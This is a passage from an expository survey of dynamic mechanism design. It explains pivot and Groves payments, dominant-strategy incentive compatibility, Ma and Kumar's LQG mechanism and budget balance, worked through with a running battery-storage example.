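A fixed charge does not adjust when circumstances change. In their example, one participant's earnings will settle permanently at either 0 or 1 a round, with equal probability, while a second participant earns 0.4 a round. The second also receives the first's earnings and pays a fixed charge of 0.5 a round, so it expects to keep 0.4 a round. If the first participant's earnings settle at 0, the second gets 0.4 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 in every later round. It would then prefer to leave, although it would still report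 honestly if it stayed.

The problem is milder if everyone's types regularly return to values the planner knows. Cavallo and colleagues give the example of a system that starts in the same state every morning. The planner can then reset the charges daily, and participants will be willing to sign up again. A fleet of batteries might qualify if the buyer could see that they were full at dawn and nothing else about the owners' costs stayed hidden.

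Recalculating the charge every round from the others' current types would be a more general remedy, but it gives a seller a reason to damage the others' prospects. In the battery example, B's charge in round 2 would be what A and the buyer could achieve without B. This is 10(1 − q) on average if A's battery is full. If it is empty, the buyer gets nothing and A loses 10 whenever it needs its unit, so the average is −10q. If B emptied A's battery in round 1, it would therefore cut its own round 2 charge by 10.

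### The dynamic pivot mechanism

Bergemann and Välimäki's *dynamic pivot mechanism* recalculates the charge every round and adds a correction that removes the reason to do such damage. Let W₋ᵢ(θₜ) be the largest expected surplus that everyone except seller i could obtain from round t onwards. The seller's marginal contribution is

Mᵢ(θₜ) = W(θₜ) − W₋ᵢ(θₜ).

The aim is for the seller's expected profit from any round onwards to equal this amount. To achieve it, the buyer has to spread the contribution over the rounds. The share belonging to round t, which Bergemann and Välimäki call the *flow marginal contribution*, is today's contribution minus the discounted contribution the seller can expect to make from tomorrow:

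mᵢ(θₜ) = Mᵢ(θₜ) − δ E[Mᵢ(θₜ₊₁)].

A seller who earns mᵢ in every round earns Mᵢ in total, on average. The buyer therefore pays it mᵢ plus its reported cost. Written out, the payment is

pᵢ(θₜ) = [ w₋ᵢ(a*) − w₋ᵢ(a⁻) ] + δ { E[W₋ᵢ(θₜ₊₁) | a*] − E[W₋ᵢ(θₜ₊₁) | a⁻] }.

Here a* is the efficient allocation, a⁻ is the allocation that would be efficient if seller i were absent, and w₋ᵢ is the others' combined surplus in this round. The square brackets hold the ordinary VCG payment, which is how much better off the others are in this round because seller i takes part. The curly brackets hold a correction for how choosing a* over a⁻ in this round changes the surplus the others could achieve from the next round on if seller i then left. The correction pays a seller who saves the others' resources for later and charges a seller who uses them up.

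This correction can be large. In one of Bergemann and Välimäki's examples, a facility can complete one task per round for competing users. Suppose there are three users, whose tasks are worth 10, 8 and 5, and δ = 0.9. The user with the most valuable task goes first. In a single-round auction it would pay 8, the value of the task it displaces, but here that task is only delayed. Without the first user, the other two tasks would be worth 8 + 0.9 × 5 = 12.5. With it, they are worth 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25. The first user therefore pays the difference of 1.25, which is a charge of 8 for today minus a credit of 6.75 because both tasks are still waiting tomorrow.

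The proof of honesty needs only one step beyond the proof for the team mechanism. A seller who will be honest from tomorrow expects to earn Mᵢ(θₜ₊₁) = W(θₜ₊₁) − W₋ᵢ(θₜ₊₁) from then on. It would gain from making the others weaker, since that lowers W₋ᵢ(θₜ₊₁) and leaves them more dependent on it. But the correction lowers its payment today by the same expected amount. Once these cancel, its payoff is

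w(a, θₜ) + δ E[W(θₜ₊₁) | θₜ, a] − W₋ᵢ(θₜ).

This is the team payoff minus an amount that depends only on the others' current types, so honesty is again best. The argument requires independent types. If A's type helped to predict B's, A's report would change the buyer's forecast of what the others could do without A, and so change the amount subtracted. As with the team mechanism, honesty is best only when the others are honest too, so it is not a dominant strategy.

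### Pivot payments in the battery example

Without A, B would supply both units at an expected cost of 12, leaving a surplus of 8. If A sells in round 1, the others avoid B's cost of 7 and B's later costs don't change, so the correction is zero and the buyer pays A 7. If A holds its unit, it receives nothing in round 1. In round 2, it receives B's cost (1 or 9) if it supplies the buyer and nothing if it keeps the unit for itself.

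A therefore expects to make 7 − 10q by selling now and 5(1 − q) by holding.

| q | Sell in round 1: 7 − 10q | Hold: 5(1 − q) | A prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 | sell |
| 0.4 | 3 | 3 | do either |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 | hold |

The switch comes at q = 0.4, the efficient threshold. Each figure is 8 less than A's payoff under the team mechanism, because the others could achieve 8 without A.

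These payments to A are the same as it would receive in separate second-price auctions if B reported its cost honestly. The correction matters for B, who overstated its cost in the separate auctions.

Without B, the buyer could do equally well by using A's unit in either round. Suppose the buyer would use it in round 1. If B supplies in round 1 instead, A and the buyer gain nothing in that round, because the buyer would have had a free unit anyway. But A's battery is still full, which is worth 10 to them in round 2. The buyer therefore pays B 10 in round 1, all of it through the correction. If A supplies in round 1, B gets nothing in that round. In round 2, B receives 10 whenever it supplies.

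If B loses round 1, it is certain to supply in round 2 and makes 10 − 5 = 5 on average. If B wins round 1, it makes 10 − 7 = 3 in that round and another 5 on average if A turns out to need its unit, which happens with probability q. B's expected total is then 3 + 5q, so winning is better exactly when q is above 0.4. At q = 0.6, B expects to make 6 if it reports its cost truthfully. If it claimed a cost of 8.5, as it did in the separate auctions, the buyer would choose A's battery and B would expect only 5.

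In the separate auctions, B received A's bid of 5 + 5q for winning round 1. Under the pivot payments it receives 10, which is 5(1 − q) more. This increase equals the extra profit B could make in round 2 by emptying A's battery, so B no longer has a reason to empty it. At q = 0.6, the buyer's expected bill is 18, down from 18.5 when B bid strategically, and the expected total cost falls from 11 to 10.

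The same formula gives a less obvious price when participants are still learning. For a licence that bidders lease one round at a time, Bergemann and Välimäki find that the holder should pay (1 − δ)W₋ᵢ each round, and losing bidders nothing. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the holder has two rivals. One would get 5 a round from the licence. The other is equally likely to get 0 or 10 a round, and would learn which after one round of use. Without the current holder, it would be best to let the uncertain rival try the licence for a round, then give it to the other rival if it turned out to be worth 0. This plan yields an average of 5 in the first round and 7.5 in every later one, so W₋ᵢ, the discounted total, is 72.5. The holder therefore pays 7.25 a round, although neither rival expects to earn more than 5 in its first round. The price stays the same for as long as the holder keeps the licence, even if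 the holder's own estimate of the licence's value changes.

### Staying, leaving and investing

The pivot payments give every seller a reason to stay after every history, which a charge fixed at the outset cannot do. Suppose a seller can leave permanently at any time, after which the buyer follows the best plan for the others. The buyer could also follow that plan if the seller stayed, so the efficient plan yields at least as much in total. The seller receives the whole difference, so it cannot lose by staying. Even if A has sold its unit and then needs it, leaving would not help, because its battery is empty either way.

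A seller also stops paying and receiving money once it can no longer affect the allocation, a property Bergemann and Välimäki call *efficient exit*. For example, A has no further payments after the round in which it sells its only unit. The buyer could instead pay A in round 2, with interest if there were discounting, and A's incentives would in theory be the same. But A would then have to trust the buyer to pay for the unit after using it, and the buyer would have to keep accounts for sellers who could no longer affect the allocation.

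A bidder who wins nothing in a round can still owe a payment for affecting when others receive the object. In their 2017 survey, Bergemann and Välimäki describe an object that the planner can award only once, either now or next round. It is worth 5 to one bidder and either 0 or 10, with equal probability, to another, who will learn which next round. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, awarding it now yields 5 on average, while waiting yields 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, so the planner should wait. Each bidder pays 0.5 in the first round because each would have received the object at once if the other had been absent.

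Since a seller's profit equals its marginal contribution, the payments also give it the right incentive to invest in lowering its costs. Suppose A could buy a small generator that reduces the probability of needing its stored unit from 0.6 to 0.2. The expected total cost would fall from 10 to 7, and A's expected profit would rise from 2 to 5. A therefore buys the generator if it costs less than 3, which is also when the purchase is worthwhile overall. If the buyer paid A only its reported costs, A would not have this incentive.

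### How much choice the buyer has

Both mechanisms give each seller the others' surplus minus an amount that its own report does not affect. Yoon calls any efficient mechanism of this kind a *dynamic Groves mechanism*. In terms of sellers, the expected total payment to seller i from now on must have the form

Pᵢ(θ) = V₋ᵢ(θ) − Φᵢ(θ₋ᵢ),

where V₋ᵢ is what the others can expect from the efficient plan and Φᵢ is any function of their current types. The team mechanism sets Φᵢ to zero, and the pivot mechanism sets it to W₋ᵢ.

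Yoon proves that, when sellers' types are unrestricted, an efficient mechanism is within-period ex post incentive compatible if and only if it belongs to this class. Two reports that lead to the same allocation and the same future probabilities must bring the same total payment, or sellers would always choose the better-paid one. For reports that lead to different allocations, the difference in payment must equal the difference in the others' surplus. If it were off by any amount, a seller of some possible type would be close enough to the borderline to prefer the wrong allocation. In the battery example, if the buyer paid A 8 for selling in round 1 and kept the other payments the same, A would sell whenever q was below 0.6, even though it should hold when q is between 0.4 and 0.6.

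Yoon credits an earlier version of the result to Ruggiero Cavallo's 2008 paper, *Efficiency and Redistribution in Dynamic Mechanism Design*. Yoon and Cavallo both adapt a proof that Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont gave in 1977 for a single round.

Requiring types to be unrestricted is a strong assumption. Suppose everyone knows that q is either 0.2 or 0.6. The buyer then only needs A to sell in one case and hold in the other. Any round-1 payment between 6 and 8 achieves this, because q is never close enough to the borderline for such a payment to lead A to the wrong choice. Yoon (2020), in *The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains*, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for uniqueness to hold when the possible types are limited, building on similar conditions that Juan Carlos Carbajal found for a single round in 2010.

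Within the Groves class, Bergemann and Välimäki show that only the pivot mechanism also satisfies efficient exit and participation after every history. Their proof requires what they call *diverse preferences*. Every participant must have a possible type that gains nothing from any allocation, now or later. For every current allocation and every amount x, it must also have a possible type that values that allocation at x and all other current and later allocations at nothing. These types need not have a positive probability of occurring.

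Payments must equal the pivot price because some participants may care about only one allocation in one round. Suppose the pivot price of an allocation is 6. If the planner charged 8, a bidder with a value of 7 should get the allocation but would rather stay out. If the planner charged 4, a bidder with a value of 5 should not get it but would lie to obtain it. The planner could prevent that lie only by paying the bidder to be honest, but then people with no interest in any allocation would pretend to be such bidders. The planner also cannot postpone part of a payment, because a bidder with no interest in later rounds could get the allocation for less than the pivot price by leaving before the rest was due.

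### Sellers who arrive, leave or go silent

A buyer of stored energy can't expect the same batteries to be connected every day. In most older work on auctions with arrivals and departures, each participant reports its value once, on arrival. Cavallo and colleagues note that this approach doesn't work for participants who keep learning new information, because it gives them no reason to keep reporting truthfully.

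Bergemann and Välimäki handle arrivals and departures without changing the mechanism. They treat everyone who might ever take part as present from the start, and give each participant an *inactive* type, under which the participant gains and loses nothing from any allocation. A seller arrives when its type changes from inactive to something else and leaves when its type changes back, and only the seller observes these changes. A seller that deliberately connects late is therefore misreporting its type, and the usual proof shows that it cannot gain from this.

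The buyer does need to know how likely arrivals are, because they affect the best plan for those already there. Suppose that, with probability 0.5, another battery will connect in round 2 with a spare unit. The buyer then has less reason to save A's unit, and the threshold for selling in round 1 rises from 0.4 to 0.6. A's incentives adjust automatically. It still receives 7 for selling in round 1, but if it holds, it earns something in round 2 only if the other battery doesn't appear, so its expected gain from holding is 2.5(1 − q). It prefers to sell when 7 − 10q is greater than 2.5(1 − q), that is, when q is below 0.6.

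A seller may also temporarily lose its connection and be unable to report while its charge and needs keep changing. The buyer can keep planning with a forecast based on the seller's last report and the transition law, provided it settles the missed payments once the seller reconnects. A seller with a working connection would not gain by pretending to be cut off, because the buyer would have less information to plan with. The plan could not improve, and the seller's profit would fall by whatever the plan lost.

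### What the buyer must compute

To run the pivot mechanism, the buyer must find the efficient plan with all n sellers and the best plan with each seller left out in turn, which means solving n + 1 dynamic programming problems. The team mechanism needs only the plan with all n sellers.

Each problem can be enormous because the best use of one battery depends on the state of all the others. If each of 20 batteries can be at any of 10 levels of charge, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and each additional battery multiplies that number by ten. Cavallo and colleagues regard the general problem as typically intractable for this reason. Real types also include more than a level of charge. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* tracks several conditions and sorts one of them, price, into 11 bins. It keeps the calculation manageable by valuing one battery at a time and reducing the charge of the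 whole regional fleet to three levels. This is a reasonable way to estimate the value of stored energy, but it does not find the best joint plan.

The calculation is much easier if only one seller is active in each round and the others' types don't change until the buyer uses them. In the 1970s, John Gittins showed that each seller then has an index that depends only on its own type, and that the best plan is always to use the seller with the best index. In terms of costs, the index is the lowest average discounted cost the buyer could achieve by using that seller from now until some stopping point. With δ = 0.9, a contractor whose first job costs 8 and whose later jobs cost 2 has an index of 2.6. The buyer should choose it over a contractor who always costs 5, although the first job costs 3 more. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of sellers, and Cavallo and colleagues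 let the sellers do much of it.

Batteries rarely fit this special case. An idle battery may recharge or lose charge, and its owner's need for energy can change overnight. B's cost in the example also changes whether or not B supplies.

If the buyer settles for a plan that is only roughly right, the usual VCG payments may not make honesty the best choice for sellers. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) starts from this problem, which arises even in a single round because participants can exploit the quirks of an algorithm that is not optimal. Suppose the buyer's software uses A's battery in round 1 whenever A reports a q below 0.5, when the right threshold is 0.4. If q is 0.45, an honest A sells for 7 and expects to make 2.5. If A instead claims that q is 0.6, the buyer leaves its battery alone and A expects to make 2.75. This lie improves the allocation, but A has to know where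 the software goes wrong to tell it. With many sellers, each would also have to guess how the others were correcting the same software.

A relationship with no end and no discounting needs a different objective, because the total surplus may be infinite. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) maximises average surplus per round instead. Its version of the mechanism is still efficient and truthful, and participants are still willing to stay. The proof follows Bergemann and Välimäki's. This result assumes that the buyer already knows how types change; the rest of the paper deals with a buyer who has to learn this along the way.

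## Why truthful reporting is rarely a dominant strategy

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in a single-round VCG auction, but not in the team or pivot mechanism. Bergemann and Välimäki observe that it is generally not dominant in efficient dynamic mechanisms.

Truthful reporting is rarely a dominant strategy for three separate reasons. Rivals can react to what a seller does, they can make reports that the buyer's forecasts do not allow for, and the seller may later learn something that would have changed its report.

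### Rivals who react to earlier rounds

In the two-round second-price auction described earlier, A did better by losing round 1 on purpose, because B planned to bid 0 in round 2 if A won. Neither seller's cost depended on the other's or on who had won before. B's plan would lose it money, since it would win round 2 at a price of 2 and spend 7, but a dominant strategy must be best against any plan a rival might follow, including a foolish one.

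Truthful reporting is rarely dominant because participants move in turn, and this problem can arise even within one auction. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) gives an example in which bidders announce their bids one after another, and the highest bidder wins an item and pays the second-highest bid. The first bidder values the item at 10. The others plan to bid 9 if the first bid is exactly 10, and 0 otherwise. An honest bid of 10 then wins at a price of 9 and gains 1, while a bid of 11 wins at a price of 0 and gains 10. If everyone had bid at once, the others could not have based their bids on the first one, and honest bidding would have been dominant.

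When an auction repeats, simultaneous bidding within each round is not enough to make truthful reporting a dominant strategy, because round-2 bids can still depend on what happened in round 1. Keeping the bids secret doesn't help either, because B's plan required it to know only whether it had won.

A dominant strategy exists again if no bidder can influence later prices. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026), a paper about datacentre networks, proves this for a bidder that takes part in repeated second-price auctions until it has won a certain number. Its best bid is its expected payoff from this round on if it wins, before paying for the round, minus its expected payoff if it loses. When later prices do not depend on its bid, both amounts are fixed before it bids, so the round is equivalent to an ordinary second-price auction for an item worth the difference. A's bid of 5 + 5q in the separate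 auctions had the same form.

The assumption suits a small bidder among many, but not A and B, because B has no competitor in round 2 once A's battery is empty.

*Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments* (2025) discusses a compromise called "as-if dominant". Each participant must have a strategy that is optimal if they ignore the others' ability to respond to fine details of the history, and these strategies must also form an ex post equilibrium. This standard disregards threats like B's, and disregarding them may be reasonable when carrying out such a threat would hurt whoever made it.

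### Rivals who break the buyer's forecasts

A rival can give a seller a reason to misreport even if the rival's own reports don't react to anything. Under the pivot payments, A receives 7 for selling in round 1 or B's reported cost for supplying in round 2. Suppose q is 0.2 and B will report a cost of 9 in round 2 regardless of its actual cost.

| A's expected profit at q = 0.2 | A is honest and sells in round 1 | A overstates q and holds |
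|---|---|---|
| B is honest in round 2 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 |
| B always reports 9 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 |

If A expects B to do this, A gains 2.2 by lying, although A's lie raises the expected total cost from 7 to 8. A can't assume that B would avoid lying out of self-interest, because B receives a pivot payment of 10 whenever it supplies in round 2, and reporting 9 never changes whether it supplies.

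The proof that pivot payments are truthful fails if other sellers misreport later. In Bergemann and Välimäki's argument, a seller expects to earn its marginal contribution from the next round on, and calculating that amount requires assuming that the others' later reports will be true. In the example, the buyer estimated in round 1 that A's unit would be worth 5 on average in round 2 if A did not need it, but B's reports make it worth 9.

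*Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ma and Kumar, 2019) traces the difficulty to a rival's lies that are inconsistent from one round to the next. Suppose a third battery owner holds 3 units but reports 8, then sells 2 units and gains 1 by chance. If it next reports 7, its reports match those of an honest owner who started with 8, and honesty remains best for A. If it instead reports the true figure, 2, it upsets the forecast behind the buyer's earlier plan in a way no honest owner would, and A might have done better with a different report.

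In the battery example, the buyer could protect A by paying it a flat 5, B's average cost, for supplying in round 2. Holding would bring A 5(1 − q) on average, so A would still sell when q was below 0.4, and B's later report would no longer matter to A. This works only because A should supply in round 2 whenever it doesn't need its unit, whatever B's cost. If A's need could be worth anything from 0 to 10, A should supply only when B's cost was higher than the value of that need, and no flat price would achieve this.

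Another way to avoid relying on forecasts is to wait until the outcome is known. *Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments* compares two ways of charging buyers in a queue, where the right price for a buyer depends on what happens after it joins. If the seller delays the charge until this is known, honesty is a dominant strategy. If the seller immediately charges the average of the possible prices, honesty is best only when later buyers are truthful and the current buyer has accurate beliefs about the future. Delaying payment would not be enough for A's battery, because the buyer has to decide in round 1 whether to discharge it.

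### Sellers who would have reported differently

A seller may also regret an honest report once it learns more, as A did earlier when it sold its unit and then needed it. If A could foresee that need in round 1, it would overstate q even when the true value was 0.2, because it would end up with 7 − 10 = −3 if it reported honestly and 0 if it lied.

Athey and Segal remark that, even with a single agent, it is too much to require that truthful reporting be optimal whatever the agent's future types turn out to be.

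The buyer could try to remove the regret by making A indifferent between selling at once and holding. If the buyer paid 10 for the unit in either round, A would end up with 0 if it needed the unit and 10 if it did not, whichever it chose, so it would have no reason to lie even if it knew its future. But if A's need might be worth either 10 or 12, no single price makes A indifferent in both cases. At a price of 10, A would hold its unit if it foresaw a need worth 12, even at q = 0.2, when it should sell. At a price of 12, A would sell if it foresaw a need worth 10, even at q = 0.6, when it should hold.

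Athey and Segal make an exception for settings where allocations do not affect how types change, as in the separate second-price auctions that were fully ex post truthful. A battery that recharged fully every night, however much energy its owner had sold, might qualify. Truthful reporting would still not be a dominant strategy, because rivals could react to earlier rounds.

### When nothing is left to chance

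All three difficulties disappear if each seller knows its whole future, because the buyer then needs only one report, at the start. In Ma and Kumar's version, each agent reports its costs, its current state and how that state responds to allocations. An independent system operator, the body that balances supply and demand on a power grid, calculates a plan for every round and makes a single VCG payment to each agent for the entire period. The agent's actions over all the rounds count as one large action, so the single-round proof applies and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

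In the battery example, suppose A knows from the start whether it will need its unit, and B knows whether its cost in round 2 will be 1 or 9.

| Reports | Best use of A's unit | Lump sum to A |
|---|---|---|
| A needs its unit | A keeps it | 0 |
| A has no need, B's later cost is 1 | A sells in round 1 | 7 |
| A has no need, B's later cost is 9 | A sells in round 2 | 9 |

If A needed its unit but denied it, A would receive 7 or 9 and lose 10. If A claimed a need it didn't have, it would receive nothing. A therefore does best by reporting truthfully, whether or not B's report is true, and B makes no later report that could punish A or disrupt the plan.

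Sellers must be able to deliver what they promise. Ma and Kumar ensure this by assuming that a seller suffers an infinite loss if the operator assigns it something its true state does not allow. A seller therefore gains nothing by claiming charge it does not have. A real buyer would need to set its own penalties for sellers that fail to deliver.

When the future is uncertain, a buyer could ask for a single report, but it would then have to ignore whatever the sellers learned later. At q = 0.6, the best fixed plan is for A to sell in round 1 and B in round 2, at an expected total cost of 11. A buyer who waits to hear whether A needs its unit can lower this to 10. Under the fixed plan, a VCG payment would make reporting q truthfully A's best choice on average, whatever B reported. Dominance therefore conflicts with full efficiency, which requires the buyer to use later reports.

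### Ma and Kumar's conjecture

Ma and Kumar then let each agent's state change at random. The operator knows everyone's costs, the rules by which states change and the probabilities of the random shocks, but not the states. If it repeats a VCG calculation each round with the newly reported states, truthful reporting is an equilibrium after every history, but it is not a dominant strategy because a rival may lie inconsistently.

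They conjecture that for general agents with random states, no mechanism can both maximise expected total surplus and make honesty a dominant strategy. Their argument explains why one natural mechanism fails but does not rule out all others, and they list the question as open in their conclusion. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared since. In *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games*, Satchidanandan and Dahleh (2022) wrote only that dominance may be impossible when strategies can adapt to past observations.

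A mechanism that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy is also within-period ex post incentive compatible. By Yoon's uniqueness theorem, if types are unrestricted and the mechanism is efficient, it must therefore be a dynamic Groves mechanism. However, the theorem fixes only the expected total payments, not when the buyer pays or how each payment responds to unexpected reports, so it does not settle whether any dynamic Groves mechanism makes truthful reporting dominant.

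### An exception for linear systems

Ma and Kumar propose one important exception, which engineers call the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) case. For each agent,

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + b uₜ + wₜ,

cost in round t = m xₜ² + r uₜ².

For a battery, x could be how far its charge is from the level the owner wants, and u the energy it takes in, which is negative when the battery supplies energy. The random shock w is normally distributed with mean zero, and only the owner sees it. The coefficients a, b, m and r may differ between agents, but the operator knows them all. The agents' values of u must add up to zero in each round so that supply equals demand.

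In such a system, the best actions are the states multiplied by what control engineers call the feedback gain. The gain may change from round to round, but it depends only on the coefficients, so the operator can calculate it before anyone reports.

The operator can therefore plan for each shock separately and add the plans together, without revising earlier ones. Suppose the best rule for a battery is to remove half of any deviation in each round. If the charge starts 4 units too high, the plan is to release 2 units now, 1 in the next round, and so on. If a new shock then adds 2 units, the deviation in the second round is 2 + 2 = 4, and the best release is 2, which is the 1 unit already planned plus 1 for the new shock.

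The operator therefore asks each agent to report its newest shock rather than its state. It plans a response for all remaining rounds as if no more shocks were coming, and makes a Groves payment for that response alone. The payment reflects how much the new response changes the other agents' costs, given the responses already planned.

The proof that honesty is best works backwards from the last round.

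1. In the last round, all earlier reports and plans are fixed. Each agent faces a single-round Groves mechanism for the newest shock, so honesty is best whatever the others report.
2. In the round before, every agent expects honest reports in the last one. The coming shocks average zero, and because the gain does not depend on the state, so do the adjustments that they will cause.
3. Costs are quadratic, so adding a later adjustment to today's plan gives (today + later)² = today² + 2 × today × later + later². The middle term averages zero, and today's report does not affect the average of the last term.
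4. Today's report therefore matters only through today's layer, and the single-round argument applies again. The same reasoning carries back to round 1.

Layering also handles a rival who lies and then returns to reporting truthfully. The operator never asks for the state again, so it keeps planning as if the false shock were true unless the rival cancels it with another false report.

Ma and Kumar extend the mechanism to agents who observe their own states imperfectly. They show that the mechanism still achieves the best result possible with linear rules when the shocks are not normally distributed. They also rescale the payments to avoid a deficit.

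The exception does not cover the running battery example. A's battery is either full or empty, and no battery can discharge below zero or charge beyond its capacity. Near these limits, the best action is no longer a fixed multiple of the state, so plans for separate shocks can't simply be added together.

### When the buyer does not know the coefficients

The operator also has to know how much each agent minds a deviation and how its state responds. Ma and Kumar give an example with four agents and four rounds in which the mechanism fails without this knowledge. When the operator knows these coefficients and everyone reports truthfully, agent 1 expects a net gain of 0.629. Suppose instead that agents report their own coefficients at the start. If agent 1 overstates the cost of its deviations by 30 per cent and then reports a shock of zero in every round, its expected gain rises to 0.631.

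The lie works because the reported coefficients determine the gain, and the layers fit together only if the operator uses the right gain throughout. The benefit is only about 0.3 per cent. But lying benefits the agent even when the other three agents are honest, so honesty is not an equilibrium in this version, and therefore not a dominant strategy. Under the team mechanism, the buyer could treat an agent's coefficients as part of its first type, and honesty would again be an equilibrium.

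Ma and Kumar suggest that the operator could learn the coefficients in the day-ahead market, where generators and consumers commit to trades a day early, and then use the layered payments in the real-time market. They treat the day-ahead market as one without random shocks, where a lump-sum VCG payment makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. But that argument considers the day-ahead market on its own, and an agent who knew that its day-ahead report would also set the real-time gain might have the same reason to exaggerate as agent 1.

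### How dominant is "dominant"?

Ma and Kumar's definition requires honesty to be an agent's best choice from any round on, whatever strategies the others follow later. Their theorem, however, requires all agents to be rational. In the last round, a rational agent plays its dominant strategy if it has only one. In earlier rounds, it does the same, assuming that everyone will be rational from then on. The second step of the proof relies on this assumption to treat the later reports as averaging zero.

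Without the rationality assumption, the threats described earlier are possible again. B could plan to report an enormous shock in the next round if A reports a positive one today. A's next payment depends on B's report, so A might prefer to hide its shock. The assumption rules out this plan because it would hurt B. It is sensible to believe that a rival is rational, but a strategy that is dominant in the usual sense would not depend on that belief.

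The proof also assumes that an agent's earlier reports were accurate, and honesty may no longer be best for an agent that has lied. Suppose a battery's charge rose by 4 and the owner reported no shock, so the operator made no plan to release the extra energy. If the next shock is 2 and the earlier surplus is still there, the true deviation is 6. The owner does best to report a shock of 6, because the operator then makes the plan that suits the battery's actual charge. Penta described this self-correcting behaviour. A rival who lies today has good reason to undo the lie tomorrow, and its later reports will then not average zero, so the layers do not fully remove the problem of inconsistent lies.

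The argument does establish that honesty is best for an agent who has reported truthfully so far, whatever shocks the others report today, provided their later reports are true. This is somewhat stronger than within-period ex post incentive compatibility, which also requires the others to be honest today. *The Strategic LQG System* (Ma and Kumar, 2018), an earlier version of the work, contrasted the mechanism with one by Farhadi and colleagues in which honesty is best only if the others are honest. The two guarantees are closer than that contrast suggests.

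Ma and Kumar's simulation doesn't test the stronger claim either. It has two generators and two consumers modelled as batteries. One generator expects a net gain of 27.8 if it reports its shocks truthfully, 25.4 if it always understates them by 0.1, and 25.2 if it always overstates them by 0.1. These results show only that honesty did better than two particular lies when the other three agents were honest.

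### Making inconsistent lies ruinous

Satchidanandan and Dahleh generalise a mechanism they had designed for energy storage. They require truthful reporting to be the best response to every strategy except those that would bankrupt the rival using them, and they set the payments so that inconsistent lies lead to bankruptcy. They call the result a *dominant strategy non-bankrupting equilibrium*.

In this model, the same two-stage market opens every day. In the first stage, each player reports the probabilities of its possible types, for example that its cost will be 1 or 9 with equal probability. The planner makes a preliminary decision and sets a VCG payment based on expected surplus. In the second stage, each player learns and reports its actual type, and the planner adjusts the decision. A further payment replaces the value the player reports that day with the average value implied by its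 first report.

The planner also keeps statistics. On day l, it compares how often a player has reported each type with the probabilities the player announced, and imposes a penalty if the difference is too large. The permitted difference shrinks over time and must be at least

√( ln(2 l¹⁺ᵞ) / 2l ),

where γ is any positive number. This is slightly more generous than ordinary random variation requires, so an honest player will almost certainly pay only a finite number of penalties. The penalties themselves must grow faster than the number of days. If the penalty on day l is l², for instance, a player who keeps failing the test will see its average loss grow without limit.

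Suppose B announces that its cost will be 1 or 9 with equal probability and then reports 9 every day. The frequency of 9s is 0.5 higher than announced. With γ = 1 and the smallest permitted margin, B fails the test from the eleventh day on and is eventually ruined. B could instead announce from the start that its cost will always be 9. That is also a lie, but the planner will expect the reports that follow, so A still has an incentive to be honest.

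A second test checks whether a player's reports are statistically independent of the others' reports on the same day. Without it, players could use the history of past decisions to coordinate their lies. Together, the two tests ensure that in the long run the reports of every player who avoids bankruptcy look like independent draws from the announced probabilities, which is all an honest player needs to know about its rivals.

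The guarantee covers only long-run average payoffs. Losses over any finite number of days do not affect this average, even if the penalties in the first month are large. A player also counts as honest despite lying on some days, as long as those days make up a vanishing share of the total.

The mechanism also requires each player's types to be independent across days and unaffected by the planner's earlier decisions, which is a more important restriction for batteries that carry charge over from one day to the next. The mechanism therefore does not refute Ma and Kumar's conjecture, which concerns states that persist and respond to allocations. If B's true costs tended to stay high for weeks after a heavy discharge, the planner could not tell from the frequencies of B's reports alone whether a long run of 9s was a lie.

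## Balancing the budget and keeping sellers willing to take part

The pivot mechanism's payments may not sum to zero, so someone outside the auction may have to cover a deficit. A mechanism that is only Bayesian incentive compatible can balance the budget in every round. Doing so while keeping everyone willing to take part is harder.

### Where the deficit comes from

In the battery example, everyone knew that a unit was worth 10 to the buyer, so the buyer could pay the sellers. At q = 0.2, A sells in round 1 for 7 and B sells in round 2 for 10. The buyer pays 17 for energy worth 20, and nobody else has to contribute.

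Now suppose the buyer's value is also private, so the buyer needs a reason to report it honestly. Under the pivot payments, the buyer then pays only the cost that its purchases impose on the sellers, which averages 7 (A's expected loss of 2 plus B's expected cost of 5). The sellers still receive 17, which leaves a deficit of 10. Each participant expects to gain its marginal contribution, and the deficit equals the sum of these contributions minus the total surplus. The buyer contributes 13, because there would be no trade without it, and A and B contribute 5 each. The deficit is therefore the total contribution of 23 minus the surplus of 13.

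If honesty has to be best for every combination of current types, charges that leave incentives unchanged generally cannot match the deficit in every case. Balancing the budget is easier under a Bayesian guarantee, because incentives then depend only on average payments. One participant can fund the payments that keep another honest, as long as its own reports cannot change the average amount it pays.

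### Why the single-round scheme fails over two rounds

The AGV scheme uses this freedom in a single round. Athey and Segal show what goes wrong over two rounds with an example in which a seller and a buyer can trade any quantity x in each round. The seller's cost is ½θ₁x² in both rounds. Only the seller knows θ₁, which is between 1 and 2. A unit is worth 1 to the buyer in round 1 and θ₂ in round 2. The buyer learns θ₂, which is between 0 and 1, after the first trade. Both θ₁ and θ₂ are uniformly distributed over their ranges.

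At the efficient quantity, the value of one more unit equals its cost, so the quantity is 1/θ₁ in round 1 and θ₂/θ₁ in round 2. The buyer can therefore work out θ₁ from the first trade before reporting θ₂.

Under AGV, the buyer pays the cost that its report imposes on the seller, averaged over the seller's possible types. If it reports r, the seller's round-2 cost will be r²/(2θ₁). The average of 1/θ₁ is ln 2, or about 0.693, so the buyer pays 0.347r². If the buyer did not know θ₁, honesty would be its best choice. Since it does know θ₁, it chooses r to maximise

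θ₂r/θ₁ − 0.347r²,

and its best report is θ₂/(0.693θ₁). For a buyer whose true value is 0.5, this gives the following results.

| Seller's θ₁ | Efficient quantity | Buyer's best report | Quantity traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

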